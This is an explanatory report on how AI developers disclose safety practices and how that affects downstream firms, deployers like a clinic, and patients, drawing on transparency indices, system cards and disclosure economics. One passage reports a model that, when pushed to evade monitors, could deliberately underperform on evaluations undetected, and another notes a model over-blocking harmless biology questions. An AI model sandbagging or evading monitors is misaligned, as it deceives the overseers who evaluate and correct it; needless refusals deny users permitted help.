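# Disclosure of safety practices by AI developers and its effects on deployers and third parties

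## Developers, deployers and third parties, and what passes between them

Companies that train general-purpose AI models also test them for dangerous or unreliable behaviour, add safeguards, protect them from theft and monitor how people use them. These activities are called safety practices. Safety disclosure is what a company tells others about these practices and their results, either publicly or to selected parties. Companies differ widely in how much they disclose, and most of the people who need the information are outside the company that has it.

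In a hypothetical case, a software firm buys access to a language model from the company that trained it. The firm writes instructions for the model, connects it to a medical-records system and sells the result to a clinic as a triage assistant. When a patient calls, a nurse types in the symptoms, and the assistant suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. The patient had no say in which model the firm chose, how the firm built the assistant or whether the clinic used it, and may never learn that a model was involved.

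### The roles

The company that trained the model is the developer. The software firm, which builds a product on another company's model, is a downstream developer. The clinic is the deployer: it puts an AI product to use in its own work, and it would still be the deployer if it had built the assistant itself. The patient is a third party, someone whom an AI system affects although they are neither its customer nor its user. (Many writers also say "third party" for the independent testers whom developers invite in. "Outside evaluator" is a clearer name for those.)

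The terms for these parties vary, which causes some confusion. The software firm and the clinic would both be "system deployers" in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025). *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts a firm as a downstream developer only if it modifies the model, either by fine-tuning it (training it further, usually on a much smaller dataset) or by building software around it that changes what it can do. EU law uses the term "downstream provider". The patient would be an "affected stakeholder" in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts.

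One company can hold several of these roles at once. OpenAI trains the GPT models, sells access to them and runs the GPT Store, which offers other people's versions to the public. It is also a deployer, because it uses GPT-6 Astra to write code for its own staff, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Microsoft has a safety framework for models it develops, resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and builds models into its Copilot products. The clinic could become a downstream developer if it trained the assistant further on its own records. Raman and colleagues note that a deployer who changes a model substantially may also count as a provider under EU law and take on more obligations.

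Real chains are also longer and more complex than the clinic's. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers. A single developer can also have thousands of firms downstream, all of which go without any information it leaves out. Figures collected by Williams and colleagues show that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

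### Who can see what

Suppose the assistant rates a heart attack as able to wait until next week. The model may be bad at recognising heart attacks described in unusual words, and the developer's tests might have shown this. The developer may have changed the model last month. The software firm may have written a poor instruction, or fine-tuned the model on its own data and damaged it without noticing. (Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened models' safety training.) Or the clinic may be using the assistant for children when the firm tested it only on adults.

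Nobody in the chain can check all of these. The developer knows the training, the tests and the safeguards, but not how the clinic works or what happened to the patient. Even developers that sell mainly to businesses are short of this kind of knowledge. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what developers disclose, reported that IBM and Writer both said they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what. The clinic knows its patients, sees the nurses overrule the assistant and sometimes learns how a case ended. Raman and colleagues argue on similar grounds that deployers are best placed to catch harms that depend on the setting.

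The software firm knows its own instructions and tests and talks to both sides, but it often knows too little about the model to join the two halves up. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which deals with language models in emergency settings, points out that it is harder to see how a developer built a model once another company packages and resells it, and that the sellers may not understand the technical side of their own product. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made models and surveyed 86. Most knew what could go wrong, but their checks were often inadequate, particularly when they were choosing a model, and poor documentation was among the obstacles. So the firm might be unable to answer a sensible question from the clinic.

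*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven kinds of resource that developers and deployers have and a person seeking evidence from them lacks, including the model itself, the training data, the design documents and the logs of what the system did. For a patient whose heart attack was missed, the logs would probably matter most, but the patient would first have to find out that they exist.

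### The documents

Most of what does travel along the chain travels in six kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card (in shorter forms, model card) | Developer | Anyone | What can this model do, how did it fare in tests, and which risks and safeguards come with it? |
| Safety framework | Developer | Anyone | Which dangers does the developer test for, and what will it do if it finds one? |
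| Usage policy | Developer; the downstream developer may add its own | Customers and users, usually in public | May we use the model for this, and on what conditions? |
| Change log | Developer, or downstream developer for its own product | Customers, usually in public | Is this still the model we tested? |
| Customer documentation | Developer or downstream developer | Customers, often under a confidentiality agreement | Does the product meet our needs on security, data handling and our particular use? |
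| Incident report | Whoever caused, suffered or discovered the event | Authorities, customers, those affected or the public | What went wrong, and could it happen to us? |

A very long system card can still give a particular customer little useful information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The software firm would find about two pages on health benchmarks and a few on how the model handles conversations about suicide and disordered eating. The card describes the training data only briefly, as public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is directly available only to vetted customers. Anthropic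 labels which version each test used, so the firm has to check the label when reading a result.

Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then promises. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model is found to give novices meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's framework. The framework then required safeguards even for use by OpenAI's own staff.

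Most of this is irrelevant to the clinic. The frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. Cohere's is unusual in also covering harm from ordinary use, such as discriminatory outputs. A developer could keep every promise in a typical framework and still sell a model that is bad at triage. The frameworks also differ in whom the developer promises to inform. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had committed to sharing summaries of test results with the public, governments, staff and its board, while Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to inform governments in serious cases and had made no commitment to publish results.

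The software firm would look first at the usage policy, because a developer may forbid medical uses or attach conditions to them. All 13 developers that Wan and colleagues scored publish their permitted and prohibited uses. But a developer may permit medical triage without having tested its model for it.

Change logs matter because models keep changing after customers have tested them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology-related requests the model blocks by about 85%. Anthropic wanted to stop it from blocking harmless questions, and continued to bar riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change is probably good for a triage assistant, but it means that if the software firm tested the model before August, it tested one that behaved differently under the same name. Every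 company in the 2025 index publishes a change log, but Wan and colleagues found that six of them, including Amazon and Meta, disclose no version-numbering system, so a customer may struggle to tell which version it is using.

Developers also revise their documents after publishing them. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. In the log entry, OpenAI gave neither the old scores nor the size of the correction. A firm that chose the model for its health scores before the revision relied on wrong numbers, and would learn of the error only if someone went back to read the log.

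Developers share some information only with paying customers, such as security audits or answers to a hospital's questionnaire. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) examines hiring software, where the downstream developer is in much the same position as the triage firm, and concludes that the limited information EU rules require developers to pass on leaves large gaps. Contracts may have to fill those gaps. Confidential documents tend to go no further than their first recipient, because the software firm is often not allowed to share what it learns under a confidentiality agreement with the clinic, let alone with the patient. Developers sometimes compromise by publishing a redacted version, as Anthropic did with its *Risk Report* (2026).

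Incident reports have to travel up the chain as well as down. If the missed heart attack came from a flaw in the model, the clinic will probably notice first, and the developer can warn other clinics only if this clinic tells the firm and the firm tells the developer. The incidents that developers publish can be very different. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described, among other things, a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic writes these reports for governments, security teams and other developers. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, use that report to argue that different readers need different information for different decisions, and that no single document will serve them all. Both have a stake in this, since Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations,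 and Allison-Hope consults for it. But the clinic's position supports their argument, because a nurse has no use for the information about SIM cards.

### Safety, disclosure and open weights

People often treat a safe developer, a forthcoming developer and an open developer as the same thing. They are easy to pull apart.

OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-6 Astra card that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. The disclosure allowed customers to take this weakness into account, which they cannot do if a developer keeps such a finding to itself or never looks for one. Disclosure can also make a developer look worse than its rivals. Anthropic wrote in its September card that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its model acting against human intentions as "low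 rather than very low", partly because of incidents it had recently disclosed. A rival that published nothing would appear to have fewer problems, though the company that reports more faults may well be the more careful one.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. With an open-weight model, the software firm could run it on its own machines, test it as much as it liked and keep one version for years without unexpected changes. It would still not know what data the developer had used or which tests the model had failed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers of open models disclose more on average, though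 three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, ranked in the bottom half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the model cards released with open-weight models focus on performance, and that usage policies are often missing or non-binding.

Public weights do not make a model safe either. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people undid models' safety training at fairly low cost while keeping most of their abilities, and a developer has little control over weights that anyone can download. It can also be hard to establish what the developer did before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) tabulates which of five safety techniques the makers of popular open-weight models mention in their technical reports. For Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, all five entries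 read "No Mention". A firm deciding whether to build on the model cannot tell whether Stability AI used none of these techniques or used some without reporting them.

This arrangement raises two questions. How does it affect downstream developers, deployers and third parties when some developers tell them a great deal and others almost nothing? And should there be a common minimum, meaning rules that bind every developer of a given class? Those rules could be disclosure duties, which require a developer to share information however good or bad the model is, or practice standards, which require particular safety measures or results whether or not the developer discloses them. In the clinic's case, a disclosure duty might require the developer to publish how often its model underrates a heart attack, while a practice standard might keep the model out of triage until that rate fell below a set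 limit.

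## How much developers disclose, and how unevenly

AI developers vary widely in how much they disclose. For the 2025 edition of their index, Wan and colleagues asked 100 questions about each of 13 companies and gave a point for each question the company had answered adequately. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, scored 72, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs scored 66. The other ten scored below 50: Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26), Mistral (18), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14).

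### How a company earns a point

Wan and colleagues call each question an indicator. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and human labour. Thirty cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people are using it. Each comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer, and there are no half points. One indicator, for instance, is whether the developer tests for risks before release and publishes the results alongside the model, so a company that published them three months later should get no credit for it.

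Two members of the team scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to make an initial response, and many went on to correct the record or disclose more. The average score rose by almost ten points during these exchanges, and AI21 Labs gained 19. (The Stanford centre that hosts the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scores.)

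The index partly measures how much work a company is willing to put into it. Seven companies drafted their own reports and averaged 54 points. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers searched public documents themselves, with some help from an AI agent, and those companies averaged 25. Some of the difference is probably due to secrecy, but some comes from information that nobody at the company writes down until an outsider asks, such as an organisation chart of the people who build the model.

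A developer can also earn a point for information it lacks if it says so and names the party that holds it. This may explain why Writer got full marks for disclosing usage data, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. The rule is fair to developers that sell through other firms, but a clinic that wants to know how many hospitals already rely on a model may get no answer, even from a developer with full marks for usage data.

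### The fall since 2024

The average score fell by 17 points from 58 in 2024, mostly because the 2025 edition scored different companies. The nine companies in both editions lost an average of only five or six points. Among them, Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which Wan and colleagues scored for the first time in 2025, average less than 22 and lower the overall mean.

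Even the smaller loss is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed most of the indicators. Only nine are the same as in 2024, while 36 adapt old ones and 55 are new. Several are deliberately stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even in very general terms. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could easily have lost points.

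Specific answers that became less informative are better evidence of decline. In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers when it released a new version of its Titan models and give them time to switch. For its newer Nova models, it told the researchers that it does not publicly disclose its versioning protocol, although its Bedrock cloud service assigns each model a lifecycle stage. The change matters to a firm like the one that built the triage assistant, which has to retest its product whenever the model changes. OpenAI used to name Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and no longer does, but that would matter much less to a clinic.

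The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 points, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers, and 22.5 for Meta and Midjourney, which Wan and colleagues class as consumer companies. All four business sellers also drafted their own reports, which helped their scores, but the other three companies that did so (Google, OpenAI and Meta) average only 36. These groups are small, so one company can shift a group's average. Amazon sells mainly to businesses but scores slightly below the average for all companies.

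The scores are also getting old. They describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and no newer edition has appeared.

### What a customer could use

A clinic has limited use for much of this information. It would probably like to know what data a model learned from, but it doesn't need to know the carbon emissions or cost of the training run. Anthropic earned only 3 of the 34 points for what went into its model, but 43 of the remaining 66, which cover the questions closest to a customer's concerns. On those questions it disclosed about two-thirds of what the researchers looked for, a much larger share than its total of 46 out of 100 suggests. IBM earned 61 of those 66 points.

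The table below lists the indicators that a downstream developer, deployer or third party would be most likely to use. For some of them, the paper gives only percentages for a group of related indicators, so the table shows the range those percentages allow.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A change log | 13 |
| Results of ability tests | 12 |
| Safeguards that outside developers can use against attacks | 8 to 12 |
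| Extra safeguards for business customers | 8 to 12 |
| Documentation on responsible use for downstream developers | 7 to 11 |
| How it numbers and retires versions | 7 |
| The level of risk it would treat as unacceptable | 7 |
| Which outside evaluators it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Major security incidents | 9 at most |
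| Misuse incidents | 9 at most |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its tests of safeguards | 0 |

Developers tell customers much more about how to use a model than about how it performed in risk tests. Seven companies earned every available point for safeguards and guidance for people who build on or buy their models. Only three companies published evidence that their safeguards work. A software firm can therefore usually find out which protections to switch on, but seldom how effective they are. Results about abilities are easy to find, perhaps because they also serve as advertising, but no company reported how much the test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can let a model score well on a medical exam without being very good at medicine, because it has already seen the questions.

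DeepSeek earned none of the five points for safeguards and guidance. Alibaba earned two, for safeguards aimed at outside developers and at businesses, but none for documentation on responsible use. Both companies release their models' weights, so a firm could test either model itself. It would have to, because the companies provide very little help.

Disclosure about incidents is also weak. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none of the seven points for monitoring after release, which means they did not adequately disclose security incidents or misuse, and did not set out a clear process for outsiders to report a flaw. If the triage firm had built on one of these models and a nurse had noticed a dangerous pattern in the model's answers, the firm would have had no published procedure for reporting it to the developer.

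Totals can also mislead a customer who cares most about one point. Anthropic scored 11 points more than OpenAI and disclosed everything that OpenAI did except two things: the terms of its programme for rewarding people who find flaws, and what happens to users' data when they ask for its deletion. Anthropic left unclear how a deletion request would affect the training data for current and future models, which might matter more to a clinic that handles medical records than the other 99 points.

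### Grading by experts

Counting disclosures can give a vague safety policy the same score as a good one. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) addresses this by using expert grades. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute's staff collected model cards, research papers, benchmark results and other public material, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in each area.

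Four of the columns appear here. The previous edition's grades for information sharing come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Information sharing, winter 2025 | Information sharing, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Current harms, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C+ | C |
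| Meta | D- | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | C- | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D | F | C- |
| xAI | C | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | C- | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | D- | F | F |

The reviewers can consider things that a yes-or-no question misses. Wan and colleagues give a point to a company that publishes its risk thresholds, meaning the levels of danger at which it would add safeguards or hold a model back. The reviewers also ask what would happen if a model crossed one, which a customer could not learn from the thresholds alone. For xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives, and they urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

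Grading involves judgement at several points, starting with the choice of indicators. Only about half of the ten indicators under "Information sharing" concern what a company tells people about its models and their risks, such as whether it publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and whether it reports serious incidents. Others give credit for signing the EU's code of practice, answering the institute's own survey, endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and taking certain positions on regulation, so a company could inform its customers very well and still lose marks for its lobbying.

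Each reviewer also decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes the averages and keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a D means that all seven thought the company poor or that they disagreed strongly. Six of the eight companies that appear in both editions got a lower grade for information sharing in summer than in winter. They may have disclosed less, or the reviewers may have become harder to please. (The summer edition was still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's website in early December 2026.)

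The two indices agree fairly well on the eight companies they both cover. Among these, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places in each index, and Mistral is at or near the bottom. The agreement is reassuring because the teams used different methods, one counting answers and the other, a year later, forming opinions. But the three companies with the highest transparency scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, do not appear in the institute's index.

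### Products built on the models

Both indices concentrate on the companies that train models, but most people use a model inside a product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a company's databases. Twelve were chat applications, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent; five worked mainly through a browser or a device; and 13, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, automated office work. The researchers chose the 30 from 95 candidates, with a cutoff of December 31, 2025. Each agent had to be publicly available, general in purpose, able to act with some independence, and either popular or made by an important company.

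The 2025 AI Agent Index recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers but no testing of the agents. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no outside testing for 23. Of the 240 entries on safety across all the agents, 135 had no public information.

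Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find nothing public and "None" when they could confirm that something did not exist, so "None found" does not prove that nobody did any testing. They also left out anything that applied only to the underlying model. Nearly all of the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and those companies publish safety tests of their models. A firm selling one of these agents might reasonably say that the developer's system card already reports the testing.

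That reply would be inadequate. If the software firm upgraded the triage assistant to book appointments and edit patients' records, the model's system card might still be a decent guide to how well the model interprets symptoms. But it would not cover whether the assistant can cancel the wrong patient's appointment, whether a nurse has to approve a change before it happens, or how to stop the assistant halfway through a task. These depend on the tools, permissions, instructions and memory that the firm has added, which the model's developer has probably never seen.

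An agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice causes harm only if somebody acts on it, and a nurse may notice that it makes no sense. A model that makes a harmless mistake in one test in a hundred may be usable for suggestions but unsuitable for changing prescriptions. The firm therefore needs to test the whole assistant with the same permissions it will have in the clinic, then publish the results or pass them on. According to the index, very few firms publish such results, even for some of the most widely used agents. A triage assistant would be too specialised for the index to include, and fewer people would question its maker.

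### Long cards and short ones

A large share of what these indices count comes from system cards, which vary a great deal. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, are among the fuller ones. Both include unflattering findings and information the triage firm can use. Anthropic's card puts version labels on its test results, and OpenAI's provides health scores and a log of corrections. Neither company can report how the finished triage assistant behaves, because neither has tested it.

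For Llama 4, Meta published a model card but no technical report. The card includes an estimate that training the model caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. According to Wan and colleagues, Meta has not disclosed, in the card or anywhere else, which behaviours it permits, restricts or prohibits in the model. Meta had disclosed this for Llama 2, and the behaviours it was trying to limit included unqualified medical advice. That would have been one of the first things for the triage firm to read, because the firm would have learned from it that the model might hold back on the questions nurses would be asking.

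OpenAI's cards have also become less informative about how it enforces its usage policies. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI said that it used a mix of human reviewers and automated classifiers, and that repeat offenders could face warnings, suspensions or bans. The o3 card has little more than a remark that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. A deployer could have used the older description to judge how likely OpenAI was to suspend its account by mistake.

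In its report for the index, IBM gave its Granite models' scores on a test called ATTAQ in about eight lines. There were seven scores, one for each type of harm, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. IBM was also the only company to release the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests, so a software firm could check the figures or test its own version of the model. For some purposes, that is more useful than many pages of results that nobody outside the company can reproduce. The results are still narrow, and they don't cover medical judgement. IBM also labelled the scores as Granite 3.0 results, although the model in the index was Granite 3.3.

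A customer comparing cards would do better to list the three or four things that would change its decision to use a model, and look for those, than to judge the cards by length. The triage firm would want to know how the model handles medical questions, which version the developer tested, what the safeguards block by mistake, and how the firm will hear about changes.

### Whether a high scorer is safer

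A clinic cannot infer from any of these indices that the developer with the highest transparency score has the safest model. Wan and colleagues give a point for disclosing a test result whether the result is good or bad. Separately, none of the three teams set out to verify everything that companies say about themselves. IBM's 95 points are strong evidence that IBM is forthcoming but weak evidence about how Granite would perform in a clinic, and the main index that grades safety practices does not cover IBM.

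Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the Future of Life Institute's grades for both information sharing and risk assessment, but the two grades would match even if secretive companies were just as careful as the others. Reviewers can give credit only for testing that a company reveals, in public or in the survey, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly and told nobody would get a low grade for risk assessment.

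The "current harms" column is a somewhat better check because it includes results from four outside sets of safety benchmarks, which do not depend on what a company chooses to reveal. Grades in this column track disclosure less closely. Alibaba and Z.ai both get an F for risk assessment and a C- for current harms, and the institute notes that Alibaba did better than expected on the benchmarks. Meta shares slightly more information than either of them but gets a D- for current harms, so a firm that chose Meta over Alibaba for its openness would have picked the company with the lower grade. However, Anthropic, the most open of the nine companies, has the best grade in the column. The column is also not a clean measure of how safely a model behaves, because it covers privacy, watermarking and military use as well.

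There are decent reasons to expect some connection between disclosure and safety. A company that has to publish its test results has to run the tests first, and it may fix an embarrassing problem before publishing. Measuring the strength of this connection would require comparing the number of harmful incidents, relative to the amount of ordinary use, for models from open and secretive developers. Both numbers are currently missing. At least four of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index did not adequately disclose their incidents, and none gave detailed usage figures for its main model.

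## Why some developers disclose more than others

The 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index did not have to answer its questions, and IBM scored 95 while xAI scored 14. According to a well-known argument in economics, a gap this wide should close by itself, because customers will assume the worst about any company that doesn't disclose. If the argument holds for AI, a law requiring disclosure would add costs but very little information.

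### Why silence should give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the buyer can't look inside. The seller may be vague or keep quiet, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. A seller who understands this will write the true number, even if he has no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them.

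Suppose that developers sell models whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each developer knows its own model's quality, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If nobody disclosed anything, every model would sell for 50. A developer whose model rates 90 would do better to prove it and charge 90, and every other developer above 50 would also gain by disclosing. Buyers would then know that the undisclosed models lie between 0 and 50 and would pay only 25 for them, so every developer above 25 would disclose too. The price of an undisclosed model would fall to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only the developer with the worst model had no reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling.

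Now suppose that disclosure costs 10. Call the cut-off *t*, the quality at which a developer earns the same either way. Everyone below *t* stays silent, so buyers expect *t*/2 from a silent developer. A developer at the cut-off who discloses earns *t* − 10. Therefore:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

A developer with a quality of 15 would earn 5 by disclosing, after paying the disclosure cost of 10, and 10 by staying silent, so it stays silent. Dranove and Jin (2010) review this literature in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* and trace the quality cut-off for disclosure to work from the early 1980s. They also report Jovanovic's finding that compulsory disclosure is wasteful when cost is the only reason for silence. In this example, compulsory disclosure would make the bottom fifth of developers spend 10 each to tell buyers roughly what the buyers had already guessed.

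The result changes a great deal if some buyers are less alert. Suppose half of them don't notice that anything is missing and assume a silent model is average, which is 50. The other half still infer *t*/2. A silent developer now earns the average of the two:

*t* − 10 = ½(*t*/2) + ½(50) = *t*/4 + 25

So ¾*t* = 35, and *t* is about 47. Nearly half of the developers don't disclose, and inattentive buyers pay 50 for their models, which average about 23. Even if disclosure were free, *t* would equal *t*/4 + 25, and developers below about 33 would still not disclose.

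### How AI differs from apples

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind full unravelling, and most of them hold less well for AI. The assumption that buyers are alert may be the most important, and Jin, Luca and Martin tested it in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). They had 212 students at New York University play 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to the other, but could not lie about it. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a more accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a higher one.

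In theory, every player with a 2 or higher should have revealed their number. Players revealed a 4 or a 5 almost every time, but a 3 89% of the time, a 2 41% of the time and a 1 6% of the time. The hidden numbers averaged 1.58, while the guessers put them at 2.02 on average. This small mistake meant that a player with a 2 did about as well by hiding it as by revealing it, so unravelling stopped there. Guesses improved when Jin and colleagues told the guessers how often players had hidden each number. In a separate experiment with full feedback after every round, players moved towards full disclosure.

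A clinic doesn't get feedback like that. It might take years to discover that a model misses unusual heart attacks, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Professional buyers are probably more suspicious than students in a guessing game, but the downstream developers Gao and colleagues interviewed often didn't check models adequately when choosing one.

Safety claims are also harder to verify than a count of apples. Grossman contrasts facts that anyone can verify with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" has no precise meaning. "Our model is safe" is much closer to the doctor's claim. Developers publish test results, but they choose the tests, and Wan and colleagues found that companies often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. If buyers cannot tell whose results are better, a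 developer with better results gains little by publishing them.

Milgrom considered buyers who can absorb only a few of the facts about a product. In his model, the seller reports the most favourable facts, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the least favourable fact reported. Probably no one reads a 200-page system card this way. The software firm that built the triage assistant would have to list the tests that the developer could have reported, find the missing ones and lower its assessment of the model for each.

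A developer may also have no result to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and hides bad ones, and buyers cannot distinguish bad news from no news. This can defeat even perfectly sceptical buyers. In the numerical example, let disclosure be free again, but suppose that half of the developers have no conclusive result, and that their models are no better or worse than the rest. The silent group then contains those developers, who average 50, and the ones hiding a result below *t*, who average *t*/2. The price of silence is the average over the whole group, and it has to equal *t* at the cut-off:

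[½ × 50 + ½ × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] ÷ [½ + ½ × (*t*/100)] = *t*

This gives a *t* of about 41. Hardly any developer would have tested its model as a triage assistant, so the firm can infer almost nothing from a developer's silence about triage. It would have much more reason for suspicion if the developer didn't mention a test that every large developer runs.

Some developers stay silent to protect trade secrets. In the example with sceptical buyers, the cut-off is always twice the cost of disclosure. If publishing gives rivals information worth 30, developers with quality below 60 don't disclose, and at a cost of 50 no developer does. The developers with the best methods may also have the most to lose by describing them, in which case silence is no longer a reliable sign of poor quality.

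In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose to reduce this commercial risk by giving different readers different information. Governments would receive everything, including details of training. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results, incidents and descriptions of safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so they know the industry's worries and also have a stake in them. The plan looks sensible for what it covers, but neither the software firm nor the clinic would receive reports. Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason for some omissions. A rival could learn very little from the rate at which a model underrates heart attacks, although it could learn a lot from a description of the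 training data.

Detailed disclosures can also help people who want to misuse a model. A prompt that reliably defeats a safeguard is useful to both researchers and attackers, and Kolt and colleagues would require the recipients of reports to have strong information security. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the prompt, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often the safeguard fails. A very specific failure rate might still show attackers where to start.

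The argument is weakest for third parties. Buyers pay for the quality they expect to benefit from, but much of an AI system's harm can fall on people like the patient, who buys nothing. Suppose buyers care about only half of a model's quality because the other half affects strangers. With a disclosure cost of 10, the cut-off satisfies *t*/2 − 10 = *t*/4, so it doubles from 20 to 40. If buyers care about only a fifth, it reaches 100 and no developer gains by disclosing. Buyers would notice a safety report and read it correctly, but they wouldn't pay enough to cover the cost of disclosure.

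Sellers may also all stay silent if disclosure would reduce demand for the whole industry. According to Dranove and Jin, this is why all cigarette makers, even those with less harmful cigarettes, were reluctant to discuss long-term harm. AI developers have not followed this pattern consistently. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, which draws attention to the technology's dangers.

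### The penalty on candour

A developer that reports its failures, as Anthropic did in its September card, can look worse than one that reports none. Two developers' models might each cause 40 serious incidents in a year. One developer finds 30 and reports them all, while the other finds five and reports none. A customer who counts reports will choose the second developer, although its model is no safer and it knows less about what is going wrong. Sceptical customers could correct for this if they knew roughly how many incidents to expect, but developers' reporting is too patchy for them to estimate that.

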